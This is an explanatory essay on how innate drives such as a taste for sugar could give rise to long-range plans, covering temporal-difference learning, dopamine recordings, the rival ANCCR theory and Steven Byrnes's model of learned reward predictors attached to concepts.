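# How Simple Innate Drives Can Lead to Long-Range Plans, and What This Implies for the Goals of AI Agents

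## The problem: from a taste for sugar to an order for next week

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, learns what to do from a signal that marks some outcomes as good and others as bad. In animals, part of that signal is innate. Food feels good to a hungry animal and injury hurts, without either being taught. Yet human adults spend much of their time on goals that no innate signal covers directly, such as getting out of debt. How the innate signal leads to such goals is an open question about the brain. It also matters to people who build artificial agents, because they write the reward rule and must then deal with whatever goals the agent forms.

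A convenient test case is someone who phones a bakery on Monday to order a cake for the following Monday. The liking for sweetness behind the call is about as innate as any human preference. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, a 2023 review, reports that newborns make a pleased expression when they taste sucrose and an aversive one when they taste something bitter or sour. The effect on the face is small. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a 2025 review, reports three to five percent more signs of liking than for plain water, up to the age of six months. But the effect appears before infants have had much chance to learn about food.

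Almost everything else in the episode is learned, including the concepts of a bakery, a telephone and a week. The sugar arrives seven days after the phone call that secured it, far too late to reward the call in any simple way.

### Reward, value and the model of the world

*Reward* is the number a learning agent receives at each moment, computed by a rule the agent did not learn. Sugar on the tongue might give +10 and a stubbed toe −5. An *innate drive* is a part of that rule that is present before learning starts. For example, an agent can start with the drive "sweet food is good when hungry", but it has to acquire the goal "get a cake from the shop on the corner".

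An agent that cared only about the reward of the present moment would never order anything. The usual remedy is to add up future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The sum is the *discounted return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each step is a day, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the tedious phone call gives a reward of $-1$, and the cake gives a reward of 10 a week later. The return from calling is then $-1 + 0.9^7 \times 10$, or about 3.8, so the call is worth making. The result depends heavily on the length of the step. If a step lasts one second, a week is 604,800 steps, and even a discount factor of 0.9999 shrinks the cake's value to practically nothing. This is some reason to doubt that a brain plans for next week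 by going through every second in between.

The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward. With the same numbers, "order placed, six days to go" has a value of about 5.3, although nothing sweet has happened yet and the reward at that moment is zero. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, for example "when a birthday is a week off, phone the bakery". Value depends on policy, since a cake in the fridge is worth little to someone whose habit is to let cakes go stale. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore writes value with the policy $\pi$ attached:

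$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_0 \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

In words, this is the average return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$.

Many learning systems have an actor, which selects actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how good those actions are. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this arrangement. When the baker says that Monday is possible, the critic's estimate goes up, and the rise serves as feedback to the actor. This feedback is usually a temporal-difference error, which compares one prediction with the next. A *world model* is a learned structure that predicts what follows from a situation or an action, such as "if I order today, there will be a cake on the table next Monday".

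In model-based learning, an agent consults such a model when it chooses, and in model-free learning it does not. Suppose a rat runs a maze with two forks, one after the other, and four boxes at the end that hold, from left to right, rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 3. A model-free rat has run the maze many times and stored a number for each turn at each fork. It picks the turn with the larger number each time, so it goes left, then right, and gets the 4. A model-based rat knows where each turn leads and what each box holds, and it finds the same route by comparing the possible routes. Now the experimenter puts both rats directly in the best box, where the reward has fallen from 4 to 1. Back at the start, the model-based rat turns right at both forks and gets the 3. The model-free rat returns to the old box, because its stored numbers for the turns will change only after it has walked the route again,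 perhaps many times.

Model-free learning alone would hardly be enough for the bakery customer. She may never have phoned this shop before, in which case she has no stored value for phoning it.

### What counts as a foresighted plan

In this report, a foresighted plan is a course of action that an agent chooses for the sake of a consequence well in the future, which the agent represents when it chooses. The choice has to depend on the represented consequence, so that news about the consequence changes the choice without further practice. If the customer hears that the bakery will be shut next Monday, she should hang up without first having to live through a Monday with no cake. The agent must also be able to combine facts it learned separately into a route to the consequence that it has never taken.

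A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn fails the test, even though the nuts feed it in January. *Do animals contemplate their future* (Römer, 2016) quotes the neuroscientist Sen Cheng, who holds that a squirrel would hoard even if people had fed it every winter of its life. Lit Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight* similarly notes that a young squirrel stores food before it has ever experienced a winter. Such a squirrel cannot have learned a model of winter, so its hoarding cannot rest on a learned expectation of hunger. Instincts like this can work very well. According to *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, innate rules may bring animals close to the best possible timing even in long-distance migration, which is one reason to expect real planning in only some species.

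Habits also fail this test, as two experiments with rats show. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although none of them had ever felt sick after a press. They seem to have combined two facts, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Most researchers, though not all, read the result this way. A year later Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply once the pellets had lost their appeal, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as before. The same movement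 can therefore be goal-directed in one rat and a habit in another, and only changing the consequence shows which it is.

Chains of learned reactions to present cues are harder to rule out. In a 2006 experiment by Mulcahy and Call, orangutans and bonobos learned to use a tube to get food from an apparatus. Later, with the apparatus out of reach, they chose between the tube and three useless objects, left the room, and came back after one or fourteen hours. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath ran a similar test with ravens, which had to pick a stone or a bottle cap and wait fifteen minutes or seventeen hours to use it. Both teams treated choosing the right object more often than chance as a sign of planning.

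Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments with a much simpler learner. It stores how rewarding each behaviour toward a stimulus has been, and also a value for the stimulus itself, so that something which regularly precedes food becomes attractive in its own right. It chooses only by comparing those stored values, as *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* explains. The real animals had a lot of training before the test (the ravens had at least 35 trials with the bottle cap), and that much training was enough for the simulated animal to prefer the useful object. Its choices followed the main patterns in the real data. Lind concludes that associative learning may account for these results completely. Apes and ravens may still plan, but a correct choice after a long delay is poor evidence that they do.

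This is why the definition requires a new route. According to *Ants Can Anticipate the Following Quantity in an Arithmetic Sequence*, the biologist Sara Shettleworth also counts planning as genuine only if the action is novel, and she adds that it must suit a future motivational state different from the present one. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, call this second requirement the gold standard in animal research. It is too strict here, because a person who craves cake now and orders one for next week is planning, even though the order matches the present craving. Ordering the cake while nauseous is harder, and an explanation of ordinary planning does not automatically cover it. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) suggest in *The evolution of foresight* that memory systems differ by degrees in how flexibly they let an animal anticipate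 the future, so any line between planning and other behavior will be blurred in places.

### A learner and its built-in teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has given the fullest account of how a brain might get from drives to plans in this sense. He starts by dividing the brain into parts that have to learn their content and parts that don't. In *Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026, he estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". This *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning algorithms and layout are innate, but its adjustable parameters start out random and its early output is useless to the infant. Over the years it builds the person's world model, including every concept the person has, from "grass" to "I am eating cake".

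The rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that encodes particular rules for particular states. Its rules include "when cold, get goosebumps" and "when under-nourished, start rewarding the cortex for getting food". Some of these rules produce behaviour directly. For example, a brainstem circuit makes mice flee from an expanding dark blob overhead, which often means a bird. Other rules send rewards and corrections to the Learning Subsystem, and on this view they are why a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel things and a human's learns human things. Each subsystem receives its own sensory input. Taste signals, for instance, go both to the gustatory cortex and to a nucleus in the medulla, part of the brainstem.

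The division creates what one can call the interface problem. To support a cake order, hardwired circuits must respond favourably to the thought of next week's cake. But that thought is a pattern of activity in cells whose meaning came from one person's experience, and the genome could not specify in advance which cells those would be. It can wire an innate circuit to the tongue, but not to the learned concept "bakery". An essay in the magazine Asterisk links this to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, and gives the example of a researcher who feels shame after blundering in front of a scientist he admires. The shame probably draws on innate circuitry, yet nothing in the brainstem encodes "scientist".

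Byrnes proposes to solve this with a layer of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes as input a *thought*, his term for whatever the world model is currently representing, whether a perception, a memory or a plan, and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem. Predictions of single bodily reactions, such as salivation or nausea, are called *visceral predictions*. Another predictor estimates *valence*, the brain's overall evaluation of the thought. The outputs form a short list of numbers in a format fixed by evolution, so hardwired circuits can use them without access to what the thought is about. These circuits can also overrule the predicted valence based on other information, such as pain or hunger. If the final valence is positive, the thought persists and can start to control behaviour; if it is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries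 another. Reward in textbook reinforcement learning depends only on states and actions, but in Byrnes's model it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

Byrnes's planner is roughly another chain of reactions like the one in Lind's simulated ravens, with thoughts in place of stones and bottle caps. Both rely on learned values attached to things that precede reward, which is why the proposal needs few new assumptions. But using thoughts makes a big difference. A stone has to be in front of the raven, and the raven must have experience with it, whereas a person's world model can put together the thought of an order from a bakery they have never phoned.

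### How settled the account is

Byrnes presents all this as what he currently believes and tells readers not to treat it as neuroscience consensus. He notes that the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins and others also describe a two-part brain in a similar way. But he rejects the version that pairs an old "lizard brain" with a new one, because even the earliest vertebrates had precursors of both parts.

The boldest premise is that the cortex starts empty. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes says the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him, at least about the cortex. He expects disagreement from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution supplied the mind with specialised modules. If they are right, the interface problem shrinks, because the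 genome might already specify where some concepts are located. The problem would remain for concepts such as bakeries, for which nobody proposes an innate module.

The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". Its evidence includes a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had built its specific rules into those regions, but it is weak evidence for or against the existence of Thought Assessors.

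Byrnes first published this account as a blog post in 2021, with "plan assessors" and a scorecard made up mainly of bodily reactions. In 2022 he rewrote it for *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a longer series about what reward function the builders of a brain-like AI should write. In July 2024 he gave valence a larger role because he had come to think that visceral predictions matter comparatively little for outcomes more than a few seconds away. In January 2026 he withdrew a claim about what distinguishes a serious plan from a daydream in the brain, after a reader pointed out that vividly imagining a cake probably activates the concept of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine does, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake.

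Three claims have survived these revisions, and each can be examined separately. An agent must predict reward well before it arrives. Its predictions must attach to concepts, so that after one good slice, just thinking about eating that cake makes the agent expect some sweetness. And the predictions must guide planning step by step, so that each move from musing about a cake to dialling the number looks better to the agent than the thought before it. Byrnes is least sure of this last claim. He admits that he has no particularly rigorous model of it and relies on intuition instead.

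## How predictions of reward move to earlier moments

An agent that receives a reward has to work out which earlier event led to it, such as a phone call made a week before the cake. Researchers call this the *temporal credit assignment problem*. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives the example of a dinner guest who just says "great dinner!" The cook doesn't know which of their many choices to repeat.

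Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the best-known solution. It learns from the difference between successive predictions, so it can update them before the reward arrives.

### The rule, and a chain of four states

After every step the agent computes an error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

It then uses the error to correct its estimate for the state it has just left:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

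$s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the next state, and $r_t$ is the reward for the step between them. $V(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of state $s$, which may be badly wrong at first. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The *TD error*, $\delta_t$, is positive when a step turns out better than the agent expected, because a reward arrived or the next state looks more promising. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of this error the agent corrects in each update. The arrow means "replace the old estimate with this".

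Suppose ordering a cake consists of four states: A (an idle thought about cake), B (a plan), C (order placed) and D (cake at the door). The agent leaves D by eating the cake, which gives a reward of 10, and no other step gives any reward. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all estimates start at 0.

| After episode | A: idle thought | B: plan | C: order placed | D: cake at the door |
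|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| In the limit | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In episode 1 the agent learns nothing during the first three steps, because the rewards and estimated values are all zero. Then it eats the cake, the error is 10, and D's value rises by half of that, to 5. In episode 2, when the agent moves from C to D, the error is $0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so C's value rises to 2.25. This happens even though there is no sugar at C, because the agent learns from its estimate of D, which was itself only half the correct value. B's value first changes in episode 3 and A's in episode 4. Eventually each state before D is worth 0.9 times the next one, and the errors within the chain disappear.

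The largest error also moves backward. It is at D in episodes 1 and 2, at C in episodes 3 and 4, at B in episodes 5 and 6, and at A in episode 7. Over these episodes it shrinks from 10 to about 2.3.

Once the agent has learned the chain, it can still make prediction errors in two ways. If the idle thought comes unexpectedly, from a state worth 0, the error is $0.9 \times 7.29$, or about 6.6. If the box at the door is empty, the error is −10. So if a brain uses this rule, some signal in it should jump at an unexpected reward, jump at the earliest sign of an expected one, and drop when an expected reward doesn't come.

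### Dopamine as the error signal

Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and the neurons that release it for reward learning are mostly in the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz recorded from such neurons in monkeys, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that their firing resembles a TD error. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* summarises the classic recordings. The neurons fire about four or five times a second at rest, and faster when a reward arrives unannounced. When a cue regularly precedes the reward, they fire faster after the cue but not after the reward. When an expected reward doesn't arrive, they fire more slowly than at rest.

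The 2013 review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a later experiment that also compared the sizes of monkeys' dopamine responses with the TD error. The monkeys worked through several steps in which the chance of reward rose towards the end, so the discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence. The responses followed the TD error closely throughout.

For a long time, no evidence supported the theory's most distinctive prediction, that the signal moves gradually to earlier moments. Recordings from trained animals show when the signal occurs after learning, but not how its timing changed during learning. Some results from animals that were still learning seemed to count against the theory. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum* reports that, in mice, the response to an expected reward fell within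 a single session, while the response to the odour that signalled the reward took weeks to grow. In simple TD models, the two responses should change together.

In *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error*, Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022) did find the shift, both in the activity of dopamine cells and in dopamine release in the ventral striatum, a major target of these cells. An earlier version, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), describes the method. Untrained mice smelled an odour and got water after a delay, and the researchers noted when dopamine peaked before the water came on each trial. Early in training the peak came late in the delay, and by the end it came just after the odour. It moved in every animal, by an average of about 4 milliseconds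 per trial during the learning phase. It moved faster in well-trained mice that had to learn that a previously worthless odour now meant water. The timing of the mice's licking did not shift, so movement is unlikely to explain the result.

Amo and colleagues point out that others had missed the shift because the travelling error is small, much as the largest error in the cake chain shrinks while it moves. Their simulations suggest that a slow fluorescent sensor adds up these small errors and makes them visible, provided the delay is long enough. Adding up errors in the same way produced no shift in a simulated learner that waits for the outcome and then updates all its predictions at once. The shift is therefore evidence for step-by-step learning in particular, rather than for reward learning in general.

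Dopamine often climbs for several seconds as an animal approaches a reward, which was another puzzle. The ramp could be value itself, as some researchers thought, or it could be a TD error. With $\gamma$ close to 1 and no reward yet, the error is roughly the change in value from one moment to the next, so it grows if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*. Each mouse stood on a wheel and watched a virtual corridor move past at constant speed, with a drop of water at the end. On some trials, the scene jumped forward to a point nearer the water. If dopamine were value, it should step up to a new level that depends only on where the mouse landed, whereas an error should produce a brief burst that is bigger for longer jumps.

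In the 2019 preprint, Kim and colleagues report bursts in 11 mice. A long jump produced a peak 2.25 times as high as the normal ramp, and a short jump to the same place produced one 1.35 times as high. When the scene froze, the signal fell back to baseline, although the mouse was no further from the water. The signal rose when the scene moved at double speed and fell when it moved at half speed. These results fit a prediction error much better than a value. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, a 2025 paper, complicates this account by reporting that mice in a virtual corridor showed ramps only when trials followed each other quickly. The simplest TD model doesn't explain this, but a discount factor that adapts to how often rewards come might.

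*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence about the wiring. The researchers used light to activate a class of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, whose activity behaves like a value estimate. The mice were untrained, so they had no reason to connect the stimulation with reward. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began, stayed below baseline while it was steady, and dropped when it stopped. A signal that only tracked change would have returned to baseline during steady stimulation, but a TD error would stay negative, because with a constant value of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9 the error is $9 - 10 = -1$ at every step. The circuit itself therefore seems to perform the subtraction in the TD rule. In a separate test, the researchers replaced natural reward with artificial stimulation of dopamine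 fibres, and mice acquired a response to the odour that came before it. That response was only about 5 percent as large as the response to unexpected water, so the circuit they isolated may not be the whole mechanism.

### A rival that looks back from the reward

In 2022 Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed a different explanation, with the unlovely name of ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). A TD learner predicts what will follow a cue. An ANCCR learner waits until a reward arrives and then checks whether the cue came before it. It stores how often rewards have had that cue before them, and converts this into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

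$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose every cake the customer received came after a phone call, but only one call in ten led to a cake. The backward association, from cakes to calls, is 100 percent. There were ten calls for each cake, so the fraction on the right is 0.1, and the forward prediction is 10 percent. On this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, rather than carrying a TD error.

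Several of the laboratory's own experiments contradicted TD learning. In one, the dopamine response to a cue grew with no bump travelling back from the reward, which conflicts directly with what Amo and colleagues saw. In another, one cue was followed by a second cue and then the reward. TD learning predicts that the response to the second cue will appear first, but the responses to both cues grew together. The researchers also suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward, and mice still learned about the first cue. Under strict TD learning, they should not have, because the value of the first cue has to pass through the second.

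The dispute has become sharper since then. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught 30 mice that water followed odour A 75 percent of the time. One group then also got unannounced water on trials that had previously been blank. Another group got the same amount of extra water, but a new odour announced it. Odour A preceded half of all rewards in both groups, so a simple backward-looking measure is the same for both. But the mice that got unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. In the other group, licking held up and dopamine fell only a little.

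TD learning can explain this. The response to odour A is the jump in value from waiting to having smelled A. Unannounced water can come at any moment, which makes waiting more valuable and the jump smaller. This explanation requires the model to include suitable states for the time between trials. Without such states, Qian and colleagues' TD model predicted no change, and with perfect timing it predicted a drop in both groups. The version that worked had an early and a late waiting state, and assumed the animal was unsure which one it was in.

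This is the weak point in the case for TD. Namboodiri's laboratory had already objected that one can always find some set of states that makes the theory fit. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training a recurrent neural network (a network with a memory of earlier inputs) only on the odours and rewards, with the TD error as its only feedback. The network developed similar states by itself.

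Two papers from early 2026 favour the backward-looking account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played mice a short tone and gave them sugar water about a second later. One group had a trial roughly every minute and the other every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. ANCCR predicts this because it has to scale how much it learns from each reward to the time since the last one. An ordinary TD model doesn't require this scaling, and the version Burke and colleagues fitted needed more total time when trials were further apart. They also ruled out some simpler explanations, including the number of trials per day and the time spent in the apparatus. The pattern broke down when trials were an hour apart, where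 the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. Mice first learned that each of two tones was followed by sugar half of the time. In one group, the researchers then played tone A without sugar. The mice stopped licking but relearned quickly once the sugar returned, so the memory had survived. In a second group, tone A also brought nothing, but sugar kept coming after tone B, and the memory of tone A did not survive. These mice relearned tone A no faster than they had first learned it, and 40 percent never relearned it. Even rewards that began more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A could erase the memory. Suppressing dopamine when the reward arrived protected the memory. ANCCR predicts this pattern, since each reward without tone A before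 it weakens the backward association. Jeong and colleagues report that the type of network Qian's group used could not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

At this stage, Byrnes's account needs only that a thought can come to predict sugar, which both theories allow. They disagree about how the prediction is learned, and the evidence hasn't settled the question. The best evidence for TD learning comes from moment-to-moment changes in dopamine, as in the experiments with the teleported mice and the stimulated circuit, while the best evidence for ANCCR comes from how fast memories form and what erases them. A brain might well do some of both. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), rats searched for rewards in a changing maze, and their dopamine signals indicated that the value of each place changed in two ways.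 Value spread step by step along paths the rats had taken, as in TD learning, and it also changed throughout the maze, as if the rats had inferred it from an internal model.

Other researchers doubt that dopamine signals only errors in predicted value. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* argues that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns, and reports that dopamine responses to reward did not fall significantly over about 800 trials, even as responses to the cue rose. The 2025 review *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value* agrees that dopamine fits the TD error well, but notes that few studies have tested whether it also helps animals learn features of rewards unrelated to value.

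### The horizon problem

These experiments all involve delays of seconds, but the cake takes a week. In the four-state chain, D gains value in the first episode and A in the fourth. More generally, a state $n$ steps from the reward gains no value until the $n$th episode. If a step in the brain lasts 0.3 seconds, a figure Byrnes uses for illustration, a week contains about two million steps. A customer who ordered one cake a week would need almost 39,000 years before the phone call felt any better than not calling. Yet people who have taken only a few holidays, or none, plan one a month ahead, which is nearly nine million steps.

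Amo and colleagues measured the signal moving back by 4 milliseconds per trial, so it would need 250 trials to move back by one second. The signal moved faster in trained mice, but nothing in the data suggests the millionfold increase that long-range plans would require.

Discounting makes things worse. In the earlier example, a discount factor of 0.9999 per second was enough to wipe out the cake's value, and measured factors are far lower. From recordings of single dopamine neurons, Campbell and colleagues estimate a factor of about 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate, though another laboratory found about 0.9. A reward of 10 is worth 0.02 when it is ten seconds away at a factor of 0.53, or a minute away at 0.9.

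The chain also depends on the agent returning to the same state A each time. Real weeks, divided into 0.3-second steps, never repeat exactly. If the customer's brain attached value to exactly what she saw and heard at 2:03 on Tuesday afternoon, it could never use that value again, even if she ordered many more cakes.

Engineers have ways to speed up the transfer of credit. The oldest is the *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the states the agent has recently visited. When an error occurs, the agent corrects its predictions for all of those states, with the largest corrections for the most recent ones. The trace is multiplied at each step by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With $\lambda = 1$, the first cake in the four-state example would raise the predicted value of A to 3.65, B to 4.05, C to 4.5 and D to 5.

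Traces take little memory. In *Learning to Predict Independent of Span*, van Hasselt and Sutton (2018) consider a robot that records a million features every 10 milliseconds. Storing a full day of these for a later update would take about 35 terabytes. Their trace-based method gives the same final predictions with 8 megabytes, however long the wait. The drawback is that the agent can't tell which states deserved the credit. In van Hasselt and Sutton's terms, $\lambda$ expresses how much the agent distrusts its intermediate predictions. With $\lambda$ at 1, it ignores them and relies on the final outcome, so it credits Monday's cake to Wednesday's sandwich and Friday's bus ride as well as to the phone call, and it needs many cakes to average out the irrelevant events. A lower $\lambda$ reduces this problem but shortens the horizon again. Even at 0.99, with steps of 0.3 seconds and no discounting,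 13 percent of the trace is left after a minute and practically none after an hour.

Another remedy is to move the reward to earlier steps. In a method called RUDDER, a separate network learns to predict an episode's total reward from the record of its steps, and the agent receives the reward at the steps where that prediction jumps. For the cake, the prediction should jump when the baker accepts the order, so most of the 10 points would arrive then, and TD learning would have only a step or two left to cover. But the network first has to be trained on many complete episodes, including some in which the agent got the cake. It also has to retain information about the order until the end of the episode, and if it identifies the wrong step, the method rewards the agent for the wrong action.

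Both remedies still divide the week into many separate moments, and both would need far more practice than people need. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this problem by attaching value to concepts that last as long as the plan does.

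## How one good experience turns a concept into a goal

Byrnes's example of a learned goal is eating another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake topped with marzipan. He supposes that he ate one slice two years ago and has wanted a second ever since. The bakery customer's goal could have begun the same way, when she tried a new cake at a friend's party.

### The first bite

As she lifts the fork, her cortex already represents something like "I am eating this cake". She didn't need a reward to learn that concept, because her brain has spent years predicting what she will see, hear and feel next, and checking each prediction against what happened. But she lacks a strong expectation of pleasure. She might have told a friend who asked that the cake would be delicious, and believed it, but her learned predictors, which she can't control at will, predicted only a fairly nice cake.

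Then the taste signals reach both the gustatory cortex and the medulla. In the medulla, hardwired circuits combine them with information about the state of her body and produce an innate reaction. She salivates, her heart rate changes, and valence becomes strongly positive.

Suppose the valence predictor predicted 2 for the bite and the hardwired reaction is 10. The Steering Subsystem sends back a correction based on the error of 8. The predictor strengthens its connections from whatever was active in the world model at the time, including the concept "I am eating this cake". With a learning rate of 0.5, it will predict 6 the next time that concept is active. An innate rule about tastes has produced a learned rule about a concept that is not in her genome.

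The same bite also trains the predictors for salivation and other bodily reactions, but these will matter much less than valence when she phones the bakery.

### Override and defer-to-predictor

Each of these predictors looks ahead only a fraction of a second (0.3 seconds in Byrnes's illustration). Byrnes extends this horizon by adding a switch that hardwired circuitry controls. In *override mode*, the circuitry receives independent evidence, such as sugar on the tongue, and sends the predictor the true value. In *defer-to-predictor mode*, it has no such evidence, so it acts on the predictor's current guess and sends that guess back as the correct answer.

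Let $c_t$ be the context at time $t$, meaning everything in the world model that the predictor receives as input, and let $f(c_t)$ be its guess. If $\Delta$ is the 0.3 seconds, the error is:

$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} R - f(c_t) & \text{in override mode} \\ f(c_{t+\Delta}) - f(c_t) & \text{in defer-to-predictor mode} \end{cases}$$

$R$ is the value that the hardwired circuitry supplies. The second line is the TD error with no reward and no discounting. While the context stays the same, this error is zero whatever the guess is, so a wrong guess can last until an override corrects it or the context changes.

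Byrnes gives the example of someone who sits downstairs, feels cold, and thinks of a cosy sweater in the bedroom. Climbing the stairs takes thirty seconds and doesn't make the person any cosier. During the climb, the brainstem has no evidence for or against the plan, so the positive guess stands and the person keeps climbing. When the sweater goes on, its warmth and softness trigger an override that confirms or corrects the guess. If the drawer is empty, the context changes and the guess falls. The earlier guess is then adjusted toward the new, lower one.

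An override can also lower a prediction. The psychiatrist David Burns recalls being afraid of heights at school until a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then the fear suddenly vanished and didn't come back. On Byrnes's reading, the unchanged context kept the predictors producing fear until a hardwired circuit overrode them because nothing bad was happening. This is a single recollection, and any theory in which fear wears off would explain it about as well.

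Unlike a textbook value, the guess estimates only the next override, not a sum of rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain works roughly this way, because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. Such an agent can still turn down a treat that will harm it badly tomorrow, but only if it thinks of tomorrow when it evaluates the treat.

### Concepts that last as long as the errand

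The horizon problem arises when every moment of a wait is a separate state. Byrnes answers that the moments share a concept. A person who takes a bus to a restaurant has "I am getting lunch" in mind both ten minutes before eating and at the first mouthful. The food causes an override, and the predictor strengthens its connection from that concept. Because the same connection produces the guess on the bus, that guess will also be higher next time.

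The earlier chain of four states shows how much this helps. There, the idle thought gained no value until the fourth cake. Now suppose that all four states share one concept, that the prediction depends only on that concept, and that there is no discounting. All four values then rise together, to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 after the first three cakes. The length of the wait makes no difference, so a week of two million steps is no harder than a chain of four. (A predictor that used nothing else would also rate the idle thought as highly as the cake at the door, so planning requires other information as well.)

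Engineers have tried something similar. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned model of the environment to compress stretches in which the next state is easy to predict, so that credit can cross them quickly instead of step by step.

This answer assumes that the agent already has the right concept. *Preferential Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) describes a problem that can arise without it, in which two actions lead to different outcomes but the states in between look the same to the agent. Suppose the customer sometimes orders from a good baker and sometimes from a bad one, but thinks of the days after either order in the same way. She then predicts the same value for Wednesday in both cases, somewhere between the values of the two cakes, and step-by-step learning gives both orders the same credit.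 An adult avoids this by keeping track of which baker has the order, which a newborn can't do. Learning a goal from one experience therefore depends on years of slower learning beforehand.

### Does the concept have to stay active?

The thought "I am getting lunch" may well stay in mind for ten minutes, but nobody thinks about a cake continuously for a week. When the customer turns from her order to her email, valence might fall from 5 to 0. Under the rule above, 0 would become the target for the thought of the order, so every interruption would make ordering cakes less attractive.

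Byrnes added a remedy in June 2026. Suppose a student wonders whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, and 0.2 seconds later hears an alarm for an appointment. Whether the appointment is pleasant or not, it gives no evidence about whether taking the square root was a good idea. Byrnes proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments, and calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages". This would let people leave a plan and return to it later without unlearning it. He believes that the outage comes from a pause in certain cells of the striatum, which a sudden demand on attention can trigger. But a phone call from the bakery to say that its oven has burned down is also a sudden demand on attention, and the customer should learn from it, so learning would have to resume after the phone rings and before the customer hears the news.

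Animals can learn to link events separated by a gap in time, but this seems to take more of the brain than linking events that overlap. Raybuck and Lattal (2011), in *Double Dissociation of Amygdala and Hippocampal Contributions*, trained mice to associate a signal with a shock. Temporarily switching off the hippocampus impaired learning when a gap separated the signal and shock, but not when they overlapped. Switching off the amygdala impaired learning when they overlapped, but not when there was a gap.

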